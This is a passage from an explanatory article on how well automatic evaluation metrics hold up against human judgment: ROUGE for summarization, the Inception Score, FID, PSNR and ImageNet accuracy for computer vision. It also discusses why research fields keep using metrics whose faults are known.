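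Unmodified BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with coverage on single articles when it used one reference. Counting single words, with very common ones such as "the" left out, raised the correlation to 0.99 for single articles and gave between 0.88 and 0.98 for groups of articles, depending on the length of the summaries. Including the common words lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.59 for the shortest summaries, which were 50 words long. Matching four-word sequences (4-grams) gave a correlation of only 0.51 on single articles.

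Each ranking had 13 to 16 entries, including some human writers or simple baselines, which probably made the entries easier to rank, as in BLEU's first validation. The assessors who gave the coverage scores, like Coughlin's raters, were comparing texts with a reference, so their agreement with ROUGE does not show that readers would find a summary clear, useful or true.

DUC's organisers adopted ROUGE almost at once. *An Introduction to DUC-2004*, the slides for that year's round, lists several versions of it as official measures, calculated against four human summaries.

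### 192 versions and faulty software

The ROUGE software's settings allow 192 versions of the metric (8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2). A user chooses one of eight ways of matching words, whether to reduce words to their stems, whether to drop common words, whether to report precision, recall or F1, and whether to average a system's scores or take the median.

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested 192 versions of ROUGE on the DUC 2004 data. She objected that coverage ignores sentence order, so an assessor could give a summary the same score with its sentences reversed. She therefore averaged coverage with the assessors' ratings of linguistic quality to get a single human score. Pearson's correlation with this score ranged from 0.29 for the worst version of ROUGE to 0.79 for the best. BLEU, which Lin and Hovy had set aside, reached 0.80, but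 its lead over the best version of ROUGE was not statistically significant.

The best version was based on precision, contrary to the usual advice. It ranked first among 192 versions on one year's data, probably partly by luck, and Graham's significance tests did not show that it was better than dozens of the others. It was, however, significantly better than the versions that researchers had recommended. When Graham used it to rescore twelve systems from a 2014 comparison, the system in fourth place moved to first, and the one in second place fell to seventh.

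Papers often didn't make clear which version of ROUGE they had used. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that reported ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce the scores. Many had also used nonstandard software with errors that made the scores wrong. Researchers seldom cite their scoring software, so nobody can reliably tell which scores are correct. Translation researchers had a similar problem with undeclared BLEU settings, but faulty code is worse because scores may not be comparable even when two papers use identical settings.

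### From DUC to neural networks

Neural networks need far more training data than DUC's few hundred articles, so researchers turned to collections from the web, above all CNN/DailyMail, which pairs news articles with the short highlights that accompanied them. Its test set has 11,490 articles, with one reference each. Extractive programs, which copy sentences or passages from the article, were joined by newer abstractive ones, which write their own sentences. ROUGE remained the default score, although Lin and Hovy had tested it on earlier programs and on references that assessors wrote for evaluation.

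In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had five people mark the important sentences in each of 100 articles. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, and at least three of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article. A single reference summary therefore reflects one writer's choice among many reasonable ones, and a program that makes another reasonable choice loses points.

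Copying an article's first three sentences, a trivial baseline, also did well. It earned a ROUGE-1 of 40.24 (on the usual scale of 0 to 100), and five of the ten abstractive systems in the comparison scored lower. The baseline's high score is partly justified, because journalists put the main news first. Readers in another experiment by Kryściński and colleagues found nearly 60% of the important information in the first third of an article. Still, years of work on neural networks had improved on the baseline's score by at most 1.35 points.

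The same researchers then asked people to rate summaries by 13 systems for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence, with five judges for each summary. Pearson's correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was between 0.06 and 0.08 for all four qualities. Kendall's correlation, calculated on rankings of the systems, was 0.27 to 0.29 overall and 0.42 to 0.48 among extractive systems. ROUGE matched the ratings least well for abstractive systems, which the field was increasingly building.

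These figures may understate how well ROUGE tracks good summaries. Adding up to nine more references per article should have made ROUGE more accurate, but its Pearson correlation with the human ratings fell slightly. The judges were ordinary English speakers, not trained assessors, and noise in their ratings would weaken any metric's correlation with them.

### A better result for ROUGE-2

A larger test a year later produced better results for ROUGE. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 leading systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. They split each reference into about ten short facts, such as "Bayern Munich beat Porto", and paid crowd workers to mark which facts a reader could infer from each summary. Of the eight metrics they tested, ROUGE-2 correlated best with the workers'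 judgments, and its lead was statistically significant for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together.

MoverScore, a newer metric that uses a neural network to compare word meanings, had been among the metrics that best matched human judgments from 2008 and 2009. On the 11 extractive systems, its correlation with the new judgments was only 0.05, although it was 0.74 for different summaries of the same article. Anyone who chose MoverScore for its results on the older data would have ranked these systems almost at random.

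The two studies disagree about ROUGE partly because they used different human scores. The 2020 study scored summaries on facts taken from the reference, as DUC's coverage scores did, so a summary got no credit for a true and important point that the reference lacked. ROUGE gives no credit for such points either, which raises its agreement with the judges. Kryściński and colleagues asked about qualities that a summary can have without resembling the reference. Together, the results suggest that ROUGE-2 is a fair measure of how much of the reference a summary reproduces, but a poor measure of the other qualities people want in a summary.

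Bhandari and colleagues also tested the metrics on only the systems that people rated highest. When the group mixed extractive and abstractive systems, every metric's correlation with human ratings fell as they narrowed the group, and some correlations turned negative. Among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high however small the group. They ran no significance tests on these figures because the groups were so small. Earlier results in machine translation had shown that correlations based on a handful of systems can vary widely by chance.

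### Gains of half a point

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, avoided very small groups by looking at pairs of systems. The usual meta-evaluation counts every pair, including those five or more ROUGE-1 points apart, which are easy to rank correctly. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers, found an average reported gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail, and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by about that much.

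They used the judgments from the 25-system study and from SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues' 2021 collection of human ratings for 16 systems on 100 articles. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgment was close to zero. So a typical published gain in ROUGE gave almost no information about which system people would prefer.

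The human scores are part of the difficulty. When systems are nearly equal, a different sample of articles can change which one people rank higher. Deutsch and colleagues simulated this by drawing new samples of the judged articles, and the human rankings from two such samples had a Kendall's correlation of at most about 0.85. ROUGE might therefore detect small improvements despite its near-zero correlation on close pairs, but nobody has shown that it can, and most papers relied on it to do so.

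Even the ordinary correlation, over all pairs, was poorly known. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have been useless or very good. Part of this uncertainty was avoidable, because earlier studies had calculated ROUGE only on the 100 articles that people had judged. Calculating it on all 11,490 takes very little computation, and it narrowed the intervals by about half on SummEval and by 16% on the other collection.

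### Factual consistency

Extractive programs copy sentences from the article, but they can mislead by leaving out context. Abstractive programs can also make claims that aren't in the article. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by abstractive programs and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article described a teacher, Brady Olson, who tackled a student who had opened fire at a school, but the summary said that Olson "opened fire on Monday morning".

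Nearly every word of that sentence could match a good reference. Adding references wouldn't solve the problem, since no reference contains every fact in an article, and a false statement can differ from a true one by a single name. A metric has to compare the summary with the article itself to find such errors. Researchers therefore began to treat factual consistency as a separate quality with its own metrics. Some of these metrics use a language model to decide whether the article supports each sentence of the summary. Others generate questions from the summary and check whether the article gives the same answers as the summary.

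A consistency score can't replace a measure of content. A program that copies one random sentence from each article would make no factual errors but would be useless as a summarizer. Evaluations need to cover consistency, content, and readability, and a single score may not show which of these a system lacks.

### Scoring summaries by large language models

Large language models made the weaknesses of reference-based scores more obvious. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which people compared summaries by GPT-3 with those of a leading system trained specifically for summarization. They preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though these scored much lower on automatic metrics, including ROUGE. This is probably because the specialized system had learned to imitate the highlights used as references, while GPT-3 followed written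 instructions and chose its own wording.

The problem extends beyond news. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) tested metrics on programs that summarize groups of medical studies. In many cases, the metrics tended to rank the programs in the opposite order from the human judges. In the blog post *why is rouge so popular*, Reiter (2022) wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in the real world, and described a student project in which it predicted usefulness poorly.

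Researchers nevertheless still use ROUGE widely. Of 21 papers with "summarization" in the title at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 19 used a reference-based metric, and 15 used ROUGE.

The main alternative is to have a language model read the article and the summary and rate the summary without a reference. Yang Liu and colleagues introduced an influential early version, G-Eval, in 2023. It gives GPT-4 a description of one quality, such as coherence, and prompts it for a score. On SummEval, its ratings of individual summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.19 for ROUGE-1. This is a large improvement but still far from close agreement, and Liu and colleagues warned that this method may favour text written by language models.

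SummEval's 16 systems all predate the experiment with GPT-3. A judge that can tell those systems apart may not be able to rank current models, whose summaries are more fluent and probably contain subtler errors. Researchers extrapolated in the same way when they used ROUGE, which had been tested on the programs of DUC 2001, to compare neural networks.

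## Which standard metrics in computer vision failed, and which held up?

BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a human-written reference. Image generators usually have no such reference, because a program that invents a face isn't meant to reproduce any particular one. Researchers can instead show people a mixture of real and generated images and ask which are fake. But Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues found in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) that the results depend on how the task is designed and how motivated the judges are. Judges got better at spotting fakes when they were given feedback on their mistakes, which made the same generator look worse.

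### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed an automatic substitute, the Inception Score. It relies on Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures. For an image x, Inception outputs a probability for each category y, written p(y|x). Averaging these probabilities over all the generated images gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is

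IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is high when Inception assigns each image confidently to one category and the images cover many categories. It is 4 if the images fall evenly into four categories and Inception is certain about each, and 1 if they all fall into one category. A generator could reach the maximum of 1,000 by repeating one clear picture per category, because the formula doesn't use real images.

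The human evidence for the Inception Score was thin. Salimans and colleagues showed crowd workers an equal mix of generated images and real ones from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and the workers classified 78.7% correctly as real or generated. This fell to 71.4% when the generated images were only the top 1% by Inception Score, so selecting by score did find somewhat more convincing fakes. But the workers were not very good judges, since the researchers could classify more than 95% correctly. Salimans and colleagues also warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, images that a network confidently assigns to a category although people see nothing from that category in them.

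Two years later, the Inception Score was the most widely used metric for image generators, and Barratt and Sharma confirmed the warning in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018). They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of one chosen category, moving to the next category with each new image. The resulting images scored 986, while the best published generators at the time scored around 10.

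Nobody would have submitted those images as a serious result, but a more practical problem was that the score depended on which copy of Inception was used. Two copies with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.7%, gave the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9. According to Barratt and Sharma, differences like this could easily account for the gains reported as state of the art. ImageNet's categories also fit other image collections badly. CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, but Inception's most frequent labels for it included "milk can" and "threshing machine".

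### The Fréchet Inception Distance

By then, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a replacement, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The paper was mainly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a network that produces images with a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones.

FID compares generated images with real ones. A program passes both sets, typically 50,000 images each, through Inception and records 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before the classification. For each set it calculates the mean m of these numbers and their covariance matrix C, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. With the subscript w for the real images,

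FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^(1/2) )

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. If Inception produced only one number per image, C would simply be the variance σ², and the formula would reduce to

FID = (m − m_w)² + σ² + σ_w² − 2σσ_w = (m − m_w)² + (σ − σ_w)²

If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

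Now suppose the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half the generated images have a value of exactly −1 and the other half exactly +1. The generated values have the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, so FID is zero, even though the generator can make only two kinds of image and the real ones vary continuously. The formula gives the true distance only when both sets of values are normally distributed, and Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking FID* that Inception's features are not. In a two-dimensional example, they compare one round cluster of points with four clusters arranged around the same centre. If the overall spread is the same, the formula gives a distance of zero.

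Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways, such as blurring them, covering them with black rectangles or mixing in pictures of other things. FID rose steadily as the damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. FID was a clear improvement, but the test covered obvious differences, as did BLEU's first validation, which mixed human translators with machines. The test is therefore weak evidence that FID could rank two good generators, which is what developers needed.

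### Tests of FID

Inception accepts only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID programs have to resize every image first. Without a slight blur beforehand, shrinking an image turns fine detail into jagged artefacts. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the two common FID programs skipped this step. They resized one set of real photographs of faces both correctly and with the standard routines, then calculated the FID between the two versions. It should have been close to zero but was 4.3, whereas the scores of recent generators on these faces typically differed by less than one point.

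Saving the real photographs as JPEG files at a common default setting, a change that people can hardly see, produced an FID of about 21. But when Parmar and colleagues trained a generator on church photographs that were already JPEGs, compressing its output too improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Like Post with SacreBLEU, they released a standard program to make scores comparable. FID also depends on the number of images. In one comparison in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), the estimated FID was about 8.1 with 10,000 images and was still falling towards zero as the sample grew.

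A deeper problem is that ImageNet's categories include bow ties and seat belts but not people or faces. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that for portraits, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where such objects appear. To test how far they could lower FID without improving any image, they generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, and calculated how often to draw each one to minimize the sample's FID. FID fell from 5.30 for a random sample to 1.78, a reduction that would normally count as a major breakthrough.

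The generator and its images had not changed, and the faces selected most often had visible flaws about as often as those selected least. The selection might still have improved the mix of faces a little. To check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recalculated the distance with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The CLIP distance fell by 4.3%, while FID fell by 66.4%, so nearly all of the gain was specific to networks trained on ImageNet's categories.

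Something similar can happen by accident, as with Projected FastGAN, a GAN that learns with the help of a network trained on ImageNet. Its FID on faces was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were more distorted, and people in an earlier study had judged its images to be worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID reliable for detecting failed training runs and tracking a run's progress, and usually for choosing settings for a single model design. Callison-Burch and colleagues had still considered BLEU suitable for similar uses.

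A year later, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) published the largest comparison with human judgment, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 people, who judged whether individual images were real. The images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. A generator's human score was the share of images that people classified wrongly. On the three datasets with larger images, no common metric based on Inception correlated strongly with this score.

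FID's errors also favoured GANs. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on the fourth, but FID often ranked them below GANs. A researcher who relied on FID would therefore have underrated the more promising approach, much as BLEU underrated Systran.

FID also rewards variety, which a test of realism doesn't measure, so diffusion models might have scored worse because their images were too alike. Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement. On ImageNet, one GAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models even though its variety was further from that of the real photographs. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, made the Fréchet distance largely agree with human judgment. The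 main problem was therefore Inception's features, and the Fréchet formula worked fairly well with better ones. But Stein and colleagues chose DINOv2 from nine networks using the same human data, with only 8 to 13 generators per dataset, so its advantage may be smaller on new generators.

Text-to-image models cover far more subjects than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID scores contradicted human ratings of these models and didn't reflect the gradual improvement of images as a model refined them. They proposed CMMD, a metric that uses CLIP's features and doesn't assume they are normally distributed.

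### FID in 2026

None of this has displaced FID. *CADMA* (2026) describes it as the dominant benchmark in image generation, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that researchers often use it without examining its limits. The formula has also spread to new fields, including protein design. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) mentions a "Protein FID" from 2025.

By FID, many recent generators produce images that resemble the training photographs more closely than other real photographs do. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set, compared with the training photographs. Many recent generators score around or below 1.5, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. When the same paper replaces Inception with several other networks, the generators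 score much worse than the real photographs.

Researchers have also begun to train generators on the metric itself, as translation researchers did with BLEU after 2003. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) rewards each generated image for how much it would lower the FID of the whole set. Such training risks what *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking", in which a generator improves on the features it is trained to match but still differs from real images in other ways. To counter this, *AdvFD* lets some of the features change as the generator learns.

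Replacing Inception may not be enough to fix FID. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) compared generated images with six sets of real photographs. They report that when the real photographs are very varied, FID can get worse as the generated images get better. The reference set still had a significant effect when they used DINOv2's features or another distance formula. Chance also affects the scores. *The FID Lottery* (2026) separates the variation from retraining a model from the variation between batches of images from one trained model. A small lead in FID could come from either.

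### Pixel errors and blurred images

Image restoration has a right answer. Researchers take a good photograph, shrink or blur it, and ask a program to recover the original. The traditional score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For ordinary images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / MSE )

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the original ones. A higher PSNR is better.

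Take a photograph of gravel so blurred that the program can no longer tell which pixels were dark (0) and which were light (200). Each was equally likely to be either. The program can invent sharp gravel, with dark and light pixels in random places, or it can play safe with weaker contrast or none at all:

| Restored image | Pixel values | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp gravel | 0 or 200 | 20,000 | 5.1 |
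| Half the contrast | 50 or 150 | 12,500 | 7.2 |
| Flat grey | 100 | 10,000 | 8.1 |

An image of sharp gravel matches the original at half its pixels and is off by 200 at the rest, while a flat grey image is off by 100 at every pixel. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses squared errors, so one error of 200 counts as much as four errors of 100. The grey image therefore scores better, even though it shows no gravel. Hair, grass and fabric in real photographs pose the same problem, so a program optimised for PSNR tends to blur them.

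In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang et al. (2018) looked for a metric closer to human perception. They collected a large set of human judgments about which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. Distances between neural network activations predicted these judgments much better than traditional metrics did, across several network designs and including networks trained without labels. Their metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares the activations for two images and weights the differences to fit the human judgments.

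LPIPS agreed with people much better than FID did, although both use networks trained to recognise objects. LPIPS compares two versions of the same picture and takes into account where each feature occurs. FID averages the features over each picture, which leaves only 2,048 numbers, and then compares whole collections of pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues doubted that so few numbers could capture much of what people notice.

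Even a better similarity metric can't remove the conflict in the gravel example. Blau and Michaeli proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) that some conflict exists for every measure of distortion, or how far a restored image is from its original. They defined perceptual quality separately, as how closely the restored images as a group match the statistics of real ones. Beyond a certain point, reducing distortion lowers the best achievable perceptual quality, and the loss is steepest when distortion is already low.

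The table shows the same pattern. Moving from flat grey to half the contrast lowers PSNR by about one decibel, and restoring the other half lowers it by two more. A program at the top of a PSNR ranking thus gives up a lot of realism for its last fraction of a decibel. The conflict tends to be milder for distortion measures that respond to the content of images, so LPIPS reduces the problem without solving it. PSNR is a valid measure of pixel error, and it failed only as a measure of how good an image looks. Compression researchers have since added realism to their theory. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off among file size, distortion and realism.

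### ImageNet accuracy

ImageNet is also the basis of a metric that held up much better: accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a classifier names the correct category. For most of the 2010s, researchers repeatedly compared classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs, so they might have been choosing designs that happened to suit those photographs.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same. If repeated use of the old test set had inflated the scores, the latest classifiers should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to build on. Instead, gains on the old photographs went with slightly larger gains on the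 new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. The original scores were misleading as absolute values but still good for comparing classifiers.

The new test set copied the old procedure, so it could not reveal that procedure's faults. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label per photograph, although many photographs show several objects. A classifier that named another object was marked wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the test photographs more carefully and found that the gains of recent classifiers were substantially smaller on the new labels. Some of the apparent progress had come from learning the quirks of the old labelling. They concluded that the new labels corrected most of the errors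 and made ImageNet useful again.

Classifiers are easier to score than image generators, since a photograph of a dog has a correct label and a generated face does not. But accuracy also had advantages over FID that a better-designed metric for generators could share. People supplied the labels, so other people could check them against the photographs and replace the wrong ones. Nobody can check the 2,048 Inception numbers used by FID that way. The test also had a known procedure that another team could repeat on new photographs. With 50,000 photographs, the random error in an accuracy of 75% is only about 0.2 percentage points, so a one-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

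Accuracy held up for ranking classifiers on photographs like ImageNet's, but it was a poor guide to whether Inception was fit to judge generated images. Two copies of Inception that Barratt and Sharma compared had almost the same accuracy, but their scores for the same photographs differed by more than 10%.

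## Why do research fields keep metrics after their faults are known?

Researchers who keep using a weak metric usually know its faults. Callison-Burch and colleagues described BLEU's main problems in 2006, and nearly every translation paper of the 2010s still used it. In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?*, Reiter (2020) rejected the explanation that researchers stayed with BLEU because so many studies had tested it. Researchers also used BLEU where the evidence was against it, such as to evaluate programs that generate text without translating, and ROUGE dominated summarization although the evidence for it was much weaker.

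Reiter suspected that researchers mostly want a way to keep score, as in a computer game, and don't much care what the points mean. If so, whichever score a field adopts for its first contests should persist. Computer vision partly contradicts this, since researchers there replaced the Inception Score with FID. Several more specific causes have better evidence.

### Low cost and comparison with earlier results

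BLEU's low cost explains why researchers prefer it to human judges, but not why they prefer it to other automatic metrics. chrF uses the same references and also costs very little to run, yet few translation papers reported it. Similarly, dividing each paper's citations among its authors takes little extra work, but researchers still use the h-index without that correction.

Researchers keep an old metric partly because it lets them compare their results with earlier work. A machine translation researcher who reports BLEU can use many years of published scores, but one who reports only a new metric has to obtain the older systems' translations and score them again. Researchers kept copying old BLEU scores even though papers computed them with different settings, which made the comparisons less useful than they looked.

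### Software, reviewers and funders

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) describes ready-made software that lets researchers test an algorithm on a standard dataset with minimal effort. The programmers who write such software make choices for everyone who uses its default settings. Their errors spread to those users too, as happened with FID and ROUGE. Good software can also help keep a metric in use. SacreBLEU made BLEU scores comparable, which was a real improvement but may also have removed one reason to look for a replacement.

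Reviewers' expectations also put pressure on authors to keep using established metrics. Koch and Peterson (2024) studied the history of AI research through archives, publication data and 45 interviews. Their paper, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reports that top scores on standard tests gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a condition for acceptance at major machine learning conferences. Authors therefore have a reason to report the expected metric even if they distrust it. One reviewer was suspicious of a translation paper that reported METEOR without BLEU, though one review doesn't show how common this attitude was.

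Funders helped create these expectations. For decades, DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions, and its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. In 1985, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA called this the common task framework, and researchers now usually call it benchmarking. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA had the authority and resources to make it the norm in AI research.

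The organizers of a shared evaluation can set the task, the data and the metric for a whole field at once. BLEU spread this way through NIST's translation evaluations, and ROUGE through DUC.

### Methods that suit the metric

A metric that helps decide which papers get published also affects which methods researchers keep working on. Koch and Peterson argue that when only top scores lead to prestigious publications, the safest career choice is to improve the current best method slightly. Researchers have little reason to spend years on an approach that starts with a low score.

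A metric can do better in later tests partly because the methods it misjudged are no longer included, which makes it look more valid than it is. BLEU underrated rule-based translation systems, and as those systems became less competitive, researchers had fewer comparisons in which BLEU was likely to fail. BLEU may not have caused their decline, since statistical and later neural systems did improve.

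### Increasing returns

Economists have a general explanation for why people keep an inferior standard when they are free to leave it, and *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) applies it to the keyboard. The typewriter's inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, rearranged the keys partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Within about twenty years, engineers had found other ways to prevent jams, and a rival keyboard had one row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY still became the standard, although probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines existed at the start of the 1880s.

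David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was more useful to an office if typists already knew its keyboard. Similarly, a metric is more useful if test sets and scoring programs already support it.
- **Economies of scale.** Each typist who learned QWERTY made it more attractive to the next employer and the next typist. Each published BLEU score gives later researchers something else to compare with.
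- **Investments that are hard to reverse.** Typists could not easily relearn their skill, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Researchers have spent years learning what they think a one-point gain in BLEU means.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and shows that chance events can lead everyone to adopt one that isn't the best. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces one of Arthur's examples. Technique A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 and rises by 3 with every ten. B would be as good as A after 30 adoptions and better after that. But the first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user chooses A too.

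Reiter describes a similar "chicken and egg" problem with evidence for new metrics. Researchers avoid a new metric because few studies have tested it, and because they avoid it, it remains little tested.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how far a better metric can fall behind. Suppose a metric's payoff to a researcher is its quality plus 3 times the share of researchers who use it. The old metric has a quality of 1 and the new one a quality of 2. If a share s of researchers use the old metric and the rest use the new one, the payoffs are

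old metric: 1 + 3s

new metric: 2 + 3(1 − s) = 5 − 3s

The old metric has the higher payoff when 1 + 3s > 5 − 3s, which means that s is greater than two thirds.

| Share using the old metric | Payoff of the old metric | Payoff of the new metric |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 5 |

If everyone used the new metric, each researcher would get 5 instead of 4. But the first person to switch would drop from 4 to about 2, so a new metric would need a quality above 4 for anyone to gain by switching first. If slightly more than a third of the field switched together, everyone else would gain by following.

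The result depends on how much researchers value a shared metric. If the multiplier were below 1 instead of 3, the new metric would be the better choice even for the first person to switch. Metrics also differ from keyboards because a researcher can easily use two at once. A paper that reports both BLEU and chrF scores can still be compared with earlier work. Yet most translation papers in the 2010s relied on BLEU alone, so the wish for comparable results can't be the only reason researchers kept using it.

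### How often do inferior standards lock in?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. QWERTY may therefore have survived because nothing else was much better. Puffert objects that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first.

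Liebowitz and Margolis also criticized Arthur's model because its users consider only current payoffs and never coordinate. In a real market, the company that owns technique B could sell it below cost to the first 30 users and raise the price later. An error that people could profit from correcting should therefore seldom last. If users would lose more than they gain by switching, keeping the old standard is the efficient choice.

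This argument is weaker for metrics than for typewriters, because nobody owns BLEU's rivals or can earn back the cost of promoting them. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their conclusion to private markets and noted that less is known about other settings. There is also stronger evidence that better alternatives exist in translation than there was for keyboards, since WMT has compared metrics with human judgments for many years.

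Still, researchers can coordinate a change of metric without a market. The WMT metrics task organisers tried to do this when they recommended moving beyond BLEU. Image-generation researchers did switch from the Inception Score to FID, perhaps because FID used the same neural network and appeared only a year later. Lock-in is a plausible explanation for BLEU's long survival, but fields can escape it, especially when they are young.

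### No agreed successor

Researchers who want to stop using an old metric also have to agree on a new one. After a decade, translation researchers had more than a hundred to choose from, but hardly any had caught on.

Having several good replacements can help the old metric. In the invented example, suppose three new metrics, each with a quality of 2, share the remaining researchers equally. Each then has a payoff of 2 + 3(1 − s)/3, or 3 − s, so the old metric stays ahead until its share falls to one half, instead of two thirds. Reiter notes that every year WMT produces many metrics that correlate better with human judgment than BLEU does. That is good for research on metrics, but a researcher who adopts this year's best may find that next year's papers use something else.

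Caution about new metrics can also be sensible. MoverScore, for example, did well on old summaries but failed on those from newer extractive systems. A field that quickly adopted each promising metric would have made some bad choices, and with each change it would have lost the ability to compare new results with old ones.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch and colleagues measured how much machine learning researchers use the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue, to study 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as facial recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, its coefficient is 0.60 after a correction for small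 samples.

By 2020, 0.60 was also the median for all tasks. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where some versions of the analysis showed a rise in concentration and others did not. Across the whole catalogue, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

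This happened even though researchers had alternatives. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets had been made for that task, but researchers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Researchers made new datasets but mostly didn't use them, much as they did with translation metrics.

The popular datasets may have been good choices despite these figures. Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to work with a dataset for a while to learn whether it is useful. Large datasets are also expensive, and sharing them lets groups with less money take part.

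### What common benchmarks gained and narrowed

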